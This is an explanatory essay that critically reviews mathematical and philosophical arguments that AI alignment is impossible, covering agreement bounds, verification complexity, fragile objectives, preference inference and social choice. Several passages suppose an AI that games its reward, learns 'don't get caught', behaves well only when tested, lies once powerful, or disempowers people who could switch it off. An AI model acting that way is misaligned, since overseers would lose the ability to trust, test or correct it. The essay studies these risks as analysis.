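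Yampolskiy quotes an earlier writer who thought the only serious approach would be to define friendliness mathematically and prove that certain AI designs would always remain friendly, and who called this "an impossible dream". He also quotes Yudkowsky, who says a proof of impossibility would have to show that, even if a low total chance of failure is allowed, either an AI cannot modify or copy itself in a way that people know to be stable, or nobody can reliably tie its decisions to the intended results. A proof that the chance of failure can never be zero does not show either of these.

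Yampolskiy accepts that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the result could be very useful and not very dangerous. He still thinks this is not enough, because he demands complete safety. But an AI with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is far safer than one with a 50% chance, and that difference matters even though neither is completely safe.

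## Complexity bounds and results on imperfect objectives

Several recent papers assume that people could align an AI, or verify that they had, and examine what resources this would take. A checker that tries every 1,000-bit input, for instance, would eventually reach the right verdict, but not until long after the stars had burned out. Other papers examine what happens when an AI's objective is almost right.

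### The cost of reaching agreement

Suppose a doctor and an AI are deciding whether to send a patient home. Neither knows the patient's true condition, but the doctor has examined the patient and the AI has read the scans. Each possible condition has a score between 0 and 1 for how good it would be to send home a patient who has it. The doctor expects a score of 0.8 and the AI expects 0.3. They take turns announcing their expectations. When the AI hears 0.8, it can infer something about what the doctor found, so it announces a revised number, and the doctor learns from that.

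In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start with the same beliefs (a common prior) and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Scott Aaronson later worked out how many messages they need to agree approximately. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) turns this into a model of alignment and drops the common prior, since a human and a machine are unlikely to have one.

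In Nayebi's game, *N* agents, some human and some AI, must agree on *M* objectives. Each objective gives a score to every possible state of some task, and a task has at most *D* states. The agents succeed if, on each objective, the expected scores of any two of them differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. The latest version of the work, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), proves that rational agents always get there within

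*T* = O(*M* *N*² *D* + *M*³ *N*⁷ / (ε² δ²)) messages.

The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors.

The first term covers the messages needed to build a common prior. Until the agents have settled, only about *N* messages can pass before one surprises an agent, who can then tell apart two states that looked the same before. With *D* states, this can happen to each of the *N* agents at most *D* − 1 times, so each objective takes about *N*²*D* messages. Once the agents share a prior, their expectations move like a random walk with steps of roughly ε. The walk can't last long because the expectations stay between 0 and 1, and the second term bounds its length.

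For one objective and two agents, the formula reduces to *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. If the state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, *D* is 2^100, or about 10^30. At a billion messages a second, 10,000 messages take ten microseconds, while 2^100 take about 40 trillion years.

That number of messages is always enough, but the agents may need far fewer. Nayebi's best lower bound that holds for every way of communicating is Ω(*M* *N*² log(1/ε)) bits, where Ω means "at least this much, apart from constant factors". This bound does not depend on *D*. For one objective, two agents and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 13 bits, far below 10^30 messages.

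He closes most of the gap for one class of conversations. In these conversations, the agents first build a common prior by satisfying a particular set of equations, and no single bit can shift the odds between two states by more than a fixed factor. The lower bound is Ω(*M* *N*² [*D*ν + log(1/ε)]) bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors are at the start. If ν is one half and *D* is 2^100, the agents need roughly 10^30 bits.

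*D* matters so much because a prior over 2^100 states is, in general, a table with 2^100 entries, and reconciling two such tables takes a huge amount of communication. But no brain or computer contains such a table. A real agent generates its probabilities from a much shorter rule, and two agents could compare their rules. Nayebi's lower bounds also prove only that agreement takes this much communication for some objectives and priors, and human values may not be among them.

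Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. But the bound rises only in proportion to *M*, the number of values, so his conclusion requires an enormous number of them. With a thousand values, two agents and ε = 0.01, the general bound is about 3 kilobytes, or roughly a page of text. Nayebi points out that *M* could be as large as *D*, with a separate objective for every state. With 2^100 states, that would give people more than a billion values for every neuron in all the human brains on Earth. The number of people is a more serious problem, because the bound grows with *N*². However, the bound requires every pair to agree, including every pair of humans, and an AI could be acceptable to people who still disagree with one another.

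Agents with limited computing power do much worse because they have to estimate one another's expectations by sampling. Nayebi works out an example with two agents who share one objective and a common prior, have very loose standards (ε = δ = 1/2), and must be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. His formula gives around 10^(10^13) calls to their basic operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But two strangers can usually get their estimates to within half the scale of each other in a minute. The figure again comes from an upper bound, so it shows only that one method of reaching agreement could take an impractical amount of computation.

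He does prove a lower bound for methods that rely on such sampling. Two agents might have nearly identical priors that differ only over a "needle", a state with a probability of around e^(−*D*). The agents then need about e^*D* samples, which is more than 10^43 when *D* is 100. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on its objective while defeating the objective's purpose, is "globally inevitable", since any finite sample will miss some rare bad states. But a state that comes up once in 10^43 tries is a threat only if an attacker or the AI looks for it, because it is too unlikely to arise by chance.

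Nayebi calls alignment "tractable in principle" under certain conditions. The agents must have few objectives, and the tasks must be small or have structure the agents can exploit. Agents with limited computing power must be able to evaluate the objective and to sample what the others would believe. If messages are noisy, the noise must vary smoothly, and uniform noise does not suffice. He advises developers to test the parts of the state space where failure would be worst instead of trying to cover all of it. In a separate paper, he proposes a small set of objectives for corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

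The game also leaves out deceit, because its agents are honest. Nayebi argues that whatever is hard for honest, perfectly rational agents can only be harder for real ones. That is a good reason to take his lower bounds seriously, but it doesn't show that what is easy for ideal agents is also easy for real ones. A real AI might agree with the doctor to within 0.01 and then do something else.

### The cost of checking

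In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao argues that verifying an AI's safety becomes infeasible once the AI is expressive enough. A system has expressiveness *m* if it can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers to any *m* inputs. With three inputs, there are eight patterns. Yao claims that people can verify a system's safety if its expressiveness is below a threshold, and that the problem is coNP-complete above it.

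In a problem of this type, one bad input proves that a system is unsafe, and anyone can check that input quickly. But a safe system may have no short proof of its safety. The obvious method is to try every input, and an input of 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of this type. Nobody knows a method that is quick on all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

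Like Rice's theorem, this result covers a whole class of systems, and individual systems can be much easier. Yao cites Reluplex, an algorithm by Guy Katz and colleagues that proves properties of particular neural networks, as promising for bounded problems.

The threshold also depends on Yao's strict standard, which counts an AI as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any possible input. Engineers could instead test by sampling whether the system fails on at most one input in a billion, the level that Yao derives elsewhere in the paper. If *n* random tests produce no failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so three billion tests without a failure would be enough. At a thousand tests a second, that takes about five weeks.

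Sampling is reliable only if the inputs the system meets in use resemble the test inputs, which they won't if an attacker chooses them, and if the system doesn't behave better when it recognizes a test. These limitations are good reasons to distrust a sample, but they are unrelated to coNP-completeness.

Yao claims that verification remains coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances". Whether that matters depends on what the tolerance ε measures, and he defines it in two ways. One is the share of inputs on which the system acts unsafely. Deciding exactly whether this share is below a bound can be very hard, but a random sample will distinguish a system well below the bound from one well above it.

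The other definition, which he calls ε-robust safety, requires the system to avoid catastrophe on every input and on all inputs within a distance ε of it. Here ε is the size of a disturbance to the input, not a rate of failure. The second requirement is redundant because those nearby inputs are already covered by the first. Whatever the value of ε, the definition therefore only requires that the system never cause a catastrophe. A proof that this is hard to verify doesn't establish how hard it is to verify a weaker standard that allows occasional failures.

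Yao argues that the acceptable error rate for an AI must approach zero as its capability grows without limit, because a more capable AI could do more damage. He relies on the F-N curve, a rule from risk engineering by which the more people an accident would kill, the less often it is acceptable. His proof assumes that the possible damage also grows without limit, but an AI cannot kill more people than there are. Suppose people accept an accident that kills 50 at most once in 5,000 years, and that their tolerance falls in proportion to the number of deaths. They would then accept the death of all eight billion people at most once in 800 billion years. That standard is extremely demanding, and counting future generations would make it stricter, but it is still a standard of tolerant alignment because the accepted risk is above zero.

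### Results about exactly zero

Another theorem in *The Alignment Trap* concerns policies, the rules by which systems turn inputs into outputs. According to Yao, if even one safety rule depends on facts about the world that the training data leave out, the set of safe policies has measure zero, meaning it takes up no volume in the space of all policies. He compares finding a safe policy to hitting an infinitely thin target.

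A set of measure zero can still have many members. A line drawn across a square has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it, but a person can easily choose a point on it. The fractions have measure zero among the numbers between 0 and 1, yet ordinary computers store nearly all their numbers as fractions. Real neural networks are also finite in number, because computers store each parameter with limited precision. If any of these networks is safe, the safe ones make up more than zero percent.

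Some safety rules also hold for every setting, as with the image classifier whose last step clips its output to the accepted range. Yao's theorem instead concerns rules that depend on something the system hasn't learned. For example, a program that must prescribe a drug at once, without knowing about a patient's allergy, will sometimes do harm however well its makers train it. It can be safe if it may ask the patient first.

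The measure-zero result depends on demanding zero error. The line in the square has no area, but a strip one hundredth as wide as the square covers 1 percent of the area. Similarly, if small changes to a network's parameters change its failure rate only slightly, every perfectly safe network is surrounded by networks that rarely fail, and together these take up volume. In that case, Yao's theorem that impossibilities carry over to small errors cannot apply. The volume may still be tiny. In a space with a thousand parameters, a region one tenth as wide as the space in every direction fills only 10^(−1000) of it, so whether training would land there is a separate question.

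Yao rests all of this on what he calls the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot write out every rule for behaving well in the real world. But to teach a rule by example, he argues, they would need examples covering the whole rule, which they could produce only if they had already written it out. The same argument would imply that networks cannot learn to recognize cats, since nobody can write out that rule either. Yet people can label pictures of cats, and networks learn from them to recognize new cats well, though not perfectly. Yao is also inconsistent about how much information safety requires. He claims to prove that safety rules contain more incompressible information than any feasible network can store, but he calls safety "a highly compressible concept" when discussing related work.

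In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) prove a much simpler theorem about language models. If training changes how probable each output is but leaves every possible output possible, a model that had some chance of producing a harmful output before training still has some chance afterward. The proof amounts to multiplying a positive probability by a positive factor, which never gives zero.

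The factor can be extremely small, though. One common form of such training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β*r*), where *r* is its reward and β sets the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose harmful answers start with a probability of 1 percent and get a reward of −1, while the rest get 0. With β = 50, the chance of a harmful answer drops to about 2 × 10^(−24). A service giving a trillion answers a day would then produce about one harmful answer every 1.4 billion years. Real training doesn't follow this formula nearly so exactly, but the theorem would hold even if it did. Dutt and colleagues write that they do not claim that alignment is impossible. The theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that blocks an output, because blocking sets its probability to zero.

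### Networks that react sharply to small changes

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, tries to rule out every remaining approach to alignment. A universal approximator is a family of systems, such as neural networks of unlimited size, that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Yao claims that every useful system of this kind must be full of "catastrophic" points, where a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. Such points need not be harmful. For example, a thermostat that switches on at 19.9 degrees and off at 20.1 has such a point.

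His argument has three main steps. He first cites a theorem of Hassler Whitney to show that almost every smooth function is dense with such points. But the theorem describes milder singularities. For typical smooth maps from one plane to another, these are folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points. These curves and points cover none of the plane's area and are not dense in it. The map also has no jump at a fold. If you move every point of a globe straight down onto a table, the map folds along the equator, but points that are close together on the globe still land close together.

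He then argues that because networks can approximate any continuous function, they can approximate catastrophic ones, so a useful network must be catastrophic. This confuses what networks as a class can do with what each network does. For example, a network with a billion neurons whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input.

Yao cites adversarial examples to show that useful networks must have these points. These are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network changes its answer. Yao takes them as evidence that real-world tasks are unstable, but they are better evidence of the opposite. If people still see a panda in an altered photograph of one, the correct answer has not changed, so the instability is in the network and not in the task.

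He also says that the share of inputs at which a network is safe from disturbances of size δ is at most *K* · exp(−α*C*/δ^*d*), where *C* is the network's complexity, *d* is the number of input dimensions, and *K* and α are constants. This bound shrinks toward zero as δ gets smaller, which is backwards, because a network should withstand small disturbances at more inputs than it withstands large ones. The proof sketch also treats every boundary between the linear pieces of a network as a catastrophe, but in ReLU networks only the slope changes at these boundaries. The ReLU itself outputs 0 for an input of −0.001 and 0.001 for an input of 0.001.

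From these results, Yao derives several corollaries, including that no universal approximator can guarantee the safety of another and that any AI able to solve the alignment problem must itself be unaligned. He reasons each time that the task requires a universal approximator and that every universal approximator is catastrophic, so the system that does the task is unsafe. Even if the main theorem were true, a system that reacts sharply to some small changes would not necessarily be unaligned. A guarantee also doesn't have to come from a reliable system, since an erratic network can propose a proof and a short ordinary program can check it line by line.

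One corollary contradicts the paper's own definitions. Yao argues that an AI that tries to make itself safer at least doubles its density of catastrophic points, but his main theorem already puts that density close to 1, the maximum, for complex networks. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that matters for safety, but the paper does not prove that they must be vulnerable, or that a vulnerable system cannot be aligned in the tolerant sense.

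### An objective that is almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Winter Cross and three colleagues, is much more careful. They imagine a group of researchers who train an AI, test whether its values are close enough to human values, and then release it to reshape the world. A function *f* gives the value humans place on each state of the world, and *g* gives the value the AI places on it. The AI has optimizing power *k*. When *k* is 0, the AI changes nothing. As *k* grows, the world becomes more likely to end up in the states that *g* scores highest.

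The Boltzmann optimizer is a simple optimizer that fits this description. If state *x* originally had probability *p*(*x*), its new probability is proportional to *p*(*x*) · e^(*k* *g*(*x*)). Cross and colleagues illustrate their model with a railroad junction where an AI controls two switches, so there are four possible states. The AI's values match human values in three of them, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, a crash. The table shows how the probabilities change if the four states start out equally likely.

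| State | Human value | AI's value | Probability at *k* = 0 | at *k* = 10 | at *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.005% |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | about 0 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | about 0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.995% |

The AI is right about three quarters of the states, but expected human value still falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to almost zero. Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic if, for every possible optimizer and any starting probabilities, expected human value falls to its minimum as *k* grows without limit.

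They then ask how strict a test must be to exclude catastrophic values. In a finite world, the test limits the share of states on which *f* and *g* may differ. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic *g* can pass any test that allows even one state to differ, because that state could be the worst one and *g* could rate it the best. The junction has only four states, but a railroad with 20 such switches has more than a million, so one state is less than a millionth of the total.

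The result is less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic *g* must then be wrong about all of them, because otherwise an optimizer could settle on a perfect state. In a world of 1,000 states where people consider 50 perfect and don't value all the rest equally, a test that keeps disagreement below 5.1 percent excludes every catastrophic *g*. An AI that passes the test could still do some damage, because *g* counts as catastrophic only if it leads to the worst outcome under every optimizer.

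In a continuous world, states are points in a space, such as the positions of many atoms, and the test requires that *f* and *g* rarely differ by more than a small amount. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any continuous *f* and however strict the test, some catastrophic *g* passes it. The main idea of the proof is to add a very thin spike to *f* at the state people consider worst. Random sampling will almost never hit the spike, but a strong enough optimizer will find it.

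The spike is the same kind of thing as Nayebi's needle. The model shows why a state too rare to matter by chance can matter a great deal under optimization. Suppose the AI gives the top score of 1 to one trillionth of all states and 0.9 to the rest. The Boltzmann optimizer is equally likely to land in either group when its optimization power *k* is about 276. At half that power, the chance of landing in the tiny group is about one in a million, so a team that watched the AI only at low power would probably see nothing wrong. At one and a half times that power, the chance of missing the tiny group is about one in a million.

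Cross and colleagues call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect that, with a strong test, the most natural values to pass will be well aligned. They acknowledge that the theorem shows only that catastrophic values can pass, so this time the pessimists are relying on an existence claim. Because *f* always passes the test, the values that pass always include those of a perfectly aligned AI too.

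To go from existence to probability, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each *g*. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that training favors simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so changing the language can make the probability of any given function as high or as low as one likes. They conclude that a useful answer would require a stronger assumption about how training works.

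In their last model, the AI has a much better starting point, since it cares about everything people care about and wants more of each, but it may trade them off differently. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet it may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. How bad this can get depends on which outcomes are possible. The AI always heads for a state in which nothing people value can increase without something else they value decreasing, and at worst it chooses the one of these states that people like least.

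Suppose a budget of 10 units can be split between two goods, *a* and *b*. People value 2*a* + *b*, so their best outcome is to spend everything on *a*, which is worth 20. An AI that values *a* + 2*b* spends everything on *b*, which people value at 10, half of what they could have had. No AI of this type can do worse in this example. With a differently shaped set of possible outcomes, such an AI could reduce human value to its minimum, though Cross and colleagues consider those shapes unnatural.

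They conclude that developers should limit optimization instead of relying only on tests before release. One design they mention is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the best few percent of its options instead of taking the best one. In the example where the AI wrongly gives its top score to one trillionth of all states, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent would choose one of those states about once in ten billion tries. But when its values are right, it gives up most of the benefit of finding the best option.

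## Arguments that human values cannot be learned or stated

The results on judge functions and imperfect objectives assume that a function can capture human values. Several philosophers and computer scientists doubt that anyone could obtain such a function. If they are right, even an AI that is fully willing to serve people might have no definite set of values to act on.

### What someone wants and how well they pursue it

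Suppose Ana always takes the cake when someone offers her cake or salad. She may like cake, or she may want to eat salad for her health but give in whenever she sees cake. In the second case, a good assistant would keep cake out of sight. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what people want from what they do. They usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, so they don't account for a consistent weakness like Ana's in the second case.

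Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. The reward function *R* scores every action in every situation. The planner *p* turns those scores into behavior, with whatever biases and weaknesses the person has. An observer sees only the behavior, *p*(*R*), and at least three explanations fit Ana's:

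- Cake scores 1, salad scores 0, and her planner picks the highest score.
- Cake scores −1, salad scores 0, and her planner picks the lowest score.
- Everything scores 0, and her planner picks cake regardless.

Watching her for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all three kinds of explanation still fit. Asking her doesn't help either, because answering a question is also behavior. If she says she loves cake, the second explanation still fits, because saying so could be one more thing she does against her own interests.

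Preferring simpler explanations doesn't reliably rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation that fits Ana must contain enough information to reproduce her behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. Each absurd explanation is just that description plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the shortest length possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the right explanation has a counterpart of almost the same length in which Ana wants the opposite of everything she really wants. One may be a few bits shorter, but switching to another programming language could reverse a gap that small.

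They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake, which can't be determined from people's behavior alone. The conjecture may be false, but the result about mirror images does not depend on it.

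An AI that plans Ana's meals without knowing which explanation is right could serve cake half the time, but it would then get half of her meals wrong whichever food she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that no plan can guarantee a better result. For every plan, there is a reward function under which the plan falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

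Armstrong and Mindermann nevertheless call this "no reason for despair". People judge one another's preferences and weaknesses all the time, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation, such as that someone who flinches from pain probably dislikes it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let an AI infer the rest.

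Examining how a person reaches a decision may also help identify their motive. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, and only the two remaining tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. Her call fits both motives, but her reasoning would differ. If she wants the money, she calls because she estimates from the cards that she will probably win, whereas if she wants Bob, she calls because she judges from his confidence that she will probably lose. Someone who could read her thought process could tell the two motives apart, provided they knew what each part of it represented.

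Even a correct explanation of a person's behavior creates a danger. If Ana wants to be healthy but keeps choosing badly, an AI that maximizes her true reward can increase it by taking the choice away from her, or by altering her until she always chooses the salad. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human", and that their framework does not yet capture self-determination. An acceptable AI would have to know what it is permitted to do to people as well as what they want.

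They see their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses the same point as one of three reasons why optimizing a formal statement of values can never, by itself, make an AI robustly aligned, meaning that it keeps the same commitments as it gains abilities and meets new situations. Developers train language models partly on people's rankings of pairs of answers. A person may prefer one answer out of deep conviction, on a whim, to conform or because they misread the question, but the recorded ranking is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that no amount of further data can resolve this ambiguity.

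Further data can resolve much of the ambiguity about what people value, once there are assumptions to interpret the data with. Asking again a week later often exposes a whim, and explaining the question usually clears up a misreading. Builders can also start from an "ought" of their own, such as "help people get what they would still want if they understood it". They don't have to prove it first, just as a gardener can trim a hedge to its owner's taste without proving that neat hedges are good. Spizzirri is right to reply that such starting points are themselves value judgments, but builders can still make one.

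### Lessons that fit the same training

Builders who know what values they want an AI to have must still find a way to instill them. The philosopher Matt Lutz, who works on the foundations of moral reasoning, argues in *AI Alignment Is Impossible* (Persuasion, 2026) that an AI could come to care about people only through reasoning or training, and that both are hopeless. He argues that reasoning fails because of Hume's gap. Hume thought that humans reach moral conclusions with the help of an inborn sympathy, but how to give an AI that sympathy is the problem to be solved. This agrees with the orthogonality thesis and leaves training as the only remaining route.

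Lutz rejects training because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2*n*, but it also fits 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), whose next term is 34. Multiplying the extra part by a suitable number can make the next term any number. Similarly, an AI punished for doing bad things might learn "don't do bad things", "don't get caught" or "act nicely only while humans can punish you". An AI trained not to demolish Phoenix to make room for a solar farm might demolish Tucson instead.

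Arvan (2025), a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes the same argument about testing in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells the truth until the AI gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. Both fit all the evidence available before that moment. The date has passed, but a function with a later date fits the evidence just as well. He says he has proved that neither safety tests nor research into the inner workings of models can reliably show which function a model has learned.

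The same reasoning would rule out most other knowledge. Every observation of gravity so far fits the rule that things fall until next Tuesday and then rise. A child who has heard people call a few dozen animals "dog" could take the word to mean "dog in this town, cat anywhere else". Nobody could learn a friend's values either, since the evidence about them is always finite. People do learn these things, so they must have an inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to favor some of the rules that fit its data over others.

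Once there is such a bias, the number of rival rules matters very little. Suppose "tell the truth" starts with a probability of 99 percent, and its infinitely many rivals have 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent, 0.125 percent and so on. Together the rivals have only 1 percent. Evidence that fits all the rules equally well leaves these probabilities unchanged, so it can't weaken a good bias or correct a bad one.

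So a lot depends on whether an AI's bias resembles a human one. With a humanlike bias, an AI that learned not to demolish Phoenix would also rule out demolishing Tucson, because someone who understands why demolishing Phoenix is wrong has learned something about cities full of people, not just one place name. A humanlike bias would also make rules that change on an arbitrary date very unlikely. But "don't get caught" is a natural rule that many people follow. Lutz himself observes that young children go to any lengths to avoid punishment until the moral instruction "clicks".

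*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why technical alignment is hard, gives a reason to expect the resemblance to fade. Today's language models learn largely by imitating people, and the essay argues that this makes it easy to get helpful and honest behavior out of them. It predicts that future AI will rely on reinforcement learning instead, and will come to treat humans as a resource to manipulate. Which rules neural networks favor is an empirical question about training, so we cannot answer it with philosophical arguments about infinitely many rules.

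Tests can also distinguish between some rival rules. "Don't get caught" and "don't do bad things" lead to different behavior when an AI believes that nobody is watching, so testers can try to make it believe that. Fooling a clever AI may be very hard, but the obstacle is practical rather than logical. Arvan's argument is stronger when it concerns power over humanity. No language model has ever had such power, so no test has shown what one would do with it, and nobody could safely run that test.

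His remedy conflicts with his argument. He thinks people could get "adequately aligned" behavior from AI the way they get it from one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. But deterrence works only on agents that respond predictably to threats. If finite evidence can't support any prediction about an AI, it can't support the prediction that these practices will deter the AI.

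Neither philosopher's argument counts against the existence of an aligned mind. "Tell the truth" is one of the functions that fit the evidence, so a model may have learned it even if nobody can be sure that it has.

### People who want different things

Suppose three people ask an AI to put a library, a park or a clinic on a vacant lot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
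| Ana | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Ben | Park | Clinic | Library |
| Carla | Clinic | Library | Park |

Two of the three voters prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the library. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two; and no one person always gets their way.

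The proof is short for rules that treat all people alike and all options alike. Each comparison in the table splits people two to one, so such a rule must treat all three splits the same way. If the majority's choice always wins, the ranking is circular, as above, and if the minority's choice always wins, it is circular in the opposite direction. The only other possibility is that a two-to-one split counts as a tie. Suppose it does, and that Ana keeps her ranking while Ben switches to library, clinic, park and Carla switches to park, library, clinic. The library then ties with the park and the park ties with the clinic, so the library must tie with the clinic. But all three prefer the library to the clinic, so it must rank higher. Arrow's full theorem also covers rules that treat people or options unequally.

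Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable includes Arrow's theorem and similar results from ethics. He takes them from Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), which suggests that Arrow's own theorem might not apply to AI. One reason is that Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they cannot compare how strongly different people feel. Suppose an AI could, and found that Ana values the library at 10, the park at 8 and the clinic at 0. In the same order, Ben values them at 0, 10 and 3, and Carla at 5, 4 and 10. The park then wins with 22 points, against 15 for the library and 13 for the clinic.

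Eckersley worried more about theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. They hold even if the AI knows exactly how well everyone's life goes. The simplest one he presents comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Let a welfare of 100 mean a superb life and 1 a life barely worth living, and compare four worlds:

- World A has a million people at 100.
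- World B has the same million at 101, plus a billion more people at 1.
- World C has 1.001 billion people at 2.
- World D has 1.001 billion people at 3.

B seems at least as good as A, because the original million are better off and the extra lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it is perfectly equal and a billion people gain. (If a billion is too few to justify the loss to the million, we can choose a larger number.) D is better than C because everyone is better off. But A seems at least as good as D, because a superb population seems at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Together, these judgments imply that A is better than itself. Any complete and consistent ranking has to reject at least one of the four, although each is attractive.

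Eckersley argued that learning values from people would not help, because their choices would form the same circle. He recommended giving AI systems uncertain objectives instead. One version lets the AI judge that it can't compare two worlds. At least two comparisons in the circle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would settle it. Another version gives each principle a probability. Since at least one of the four must be false, their probabilities of being false add up to at least 100 percent, so at least one has a 25 percent or greater probability of being false. An uncertain AI might act only when its best option is clearly ahead of the next best, and otherwise ask a person.

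He also conjectured that a powerful AI certain of an open-ended goal would almost always try to disempower everyone else, while one uncertain of its goal would not, unless others probably threatened a wide range of objectives. That exception is large, because people who can switch an AI off threaten nearly every objective it might have.

*Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018), by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, argues that no single goal can represent humanity's values without strongly conflicting with those of many people. Some people think the ideal future population is zero, for example, while many utilitarians think it should be enormous. People also disagree about whether any amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering. A reply to the forum post *AI alignment: why solving it is impossible* grants that perfect alignment with all humans is impossible, but adds, "That's why nobody is proposing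 it."

Arrow's theorem limits rules that have to be fair to everyone at once. An AI that served only Ana could copy her ranking, which would meet all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. Ben and Carla would have good reason to object, but the theorem doesn't make such an AI impossible. The theorem also doesn't stop an AI from avoiding disaster. If the options also included killing everyone in town, and all three people ranked it last, every rule that respects unanimity would rank it last too. The circle among the other three options would remain, but the AI could build any of them without a catastrophe.

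Some people might not rank extinction last. But most of those who think the ideal population is zero, such as the philosopher David Benatar, object to creating new people, which is different from wanting a machine to kill the living.

### Choices that are hard to make or hard to describe

One person's values can also conflict. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying home to care for his mother. Neither option seemed better to him, but they weren't equal either. If they had been equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly more useful post in the army, would have settled the choice. Such an improvement wouldn't have settled it, so Wang calls the options incommensurable.

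An AI that gives every option a score cannot represent a hard choice. If joining the war and staying both score 7 for a student, a slightly more useful post raises joining to 7.001, and the AI recommends joining. Some systems instead list every option that no other option beats on all counts. But that list can include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because eating the cake does better at providing cake, and nobody finds that choice hard. Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimizers can't recognize hard choices. He thinks that even if they could, they would lack the autonomy to resolve one by reconsidering their objectives, as people do when they deliberate.

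That limits one kind of design, not every possible mind. Eckersley's uncertain objectives already allow for pairs of options that are not equal even though neither is better, and an AI with such objectives could leave the choice to people. Wang himself describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, identified those that no other rule beat on every measure, and left the choice among them to policymakers. He thinks human supervision is not enough in many settings, but people can often choose a rule in advance, as they do for livers.

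Conflict between values is another of Spizzirri's three reasons. He argues that an AI that acts must choose, and that in choosing it weighs values that have no common scale. That is true, and it is equally true of Sartre's student. But if neither option is worse than the other, the AI makes no mistake by taking either one.

A superintelligence might also have options that people cannot conceive of. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines ants that have somehow aligned humans with their interests. He writes seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans, each describing a different kind of alignment.

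| What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | They never develop science, and disease destroys the colonies |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ants, and some ants die |
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, and the colonies still collapse |
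| Only pass on information | They can tell ants where food is, but not what an infection is |
| Act on their science, but only in ways that ants recognize | They steer infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | They fill the galaxy with defenses for ants that never leave Earth |
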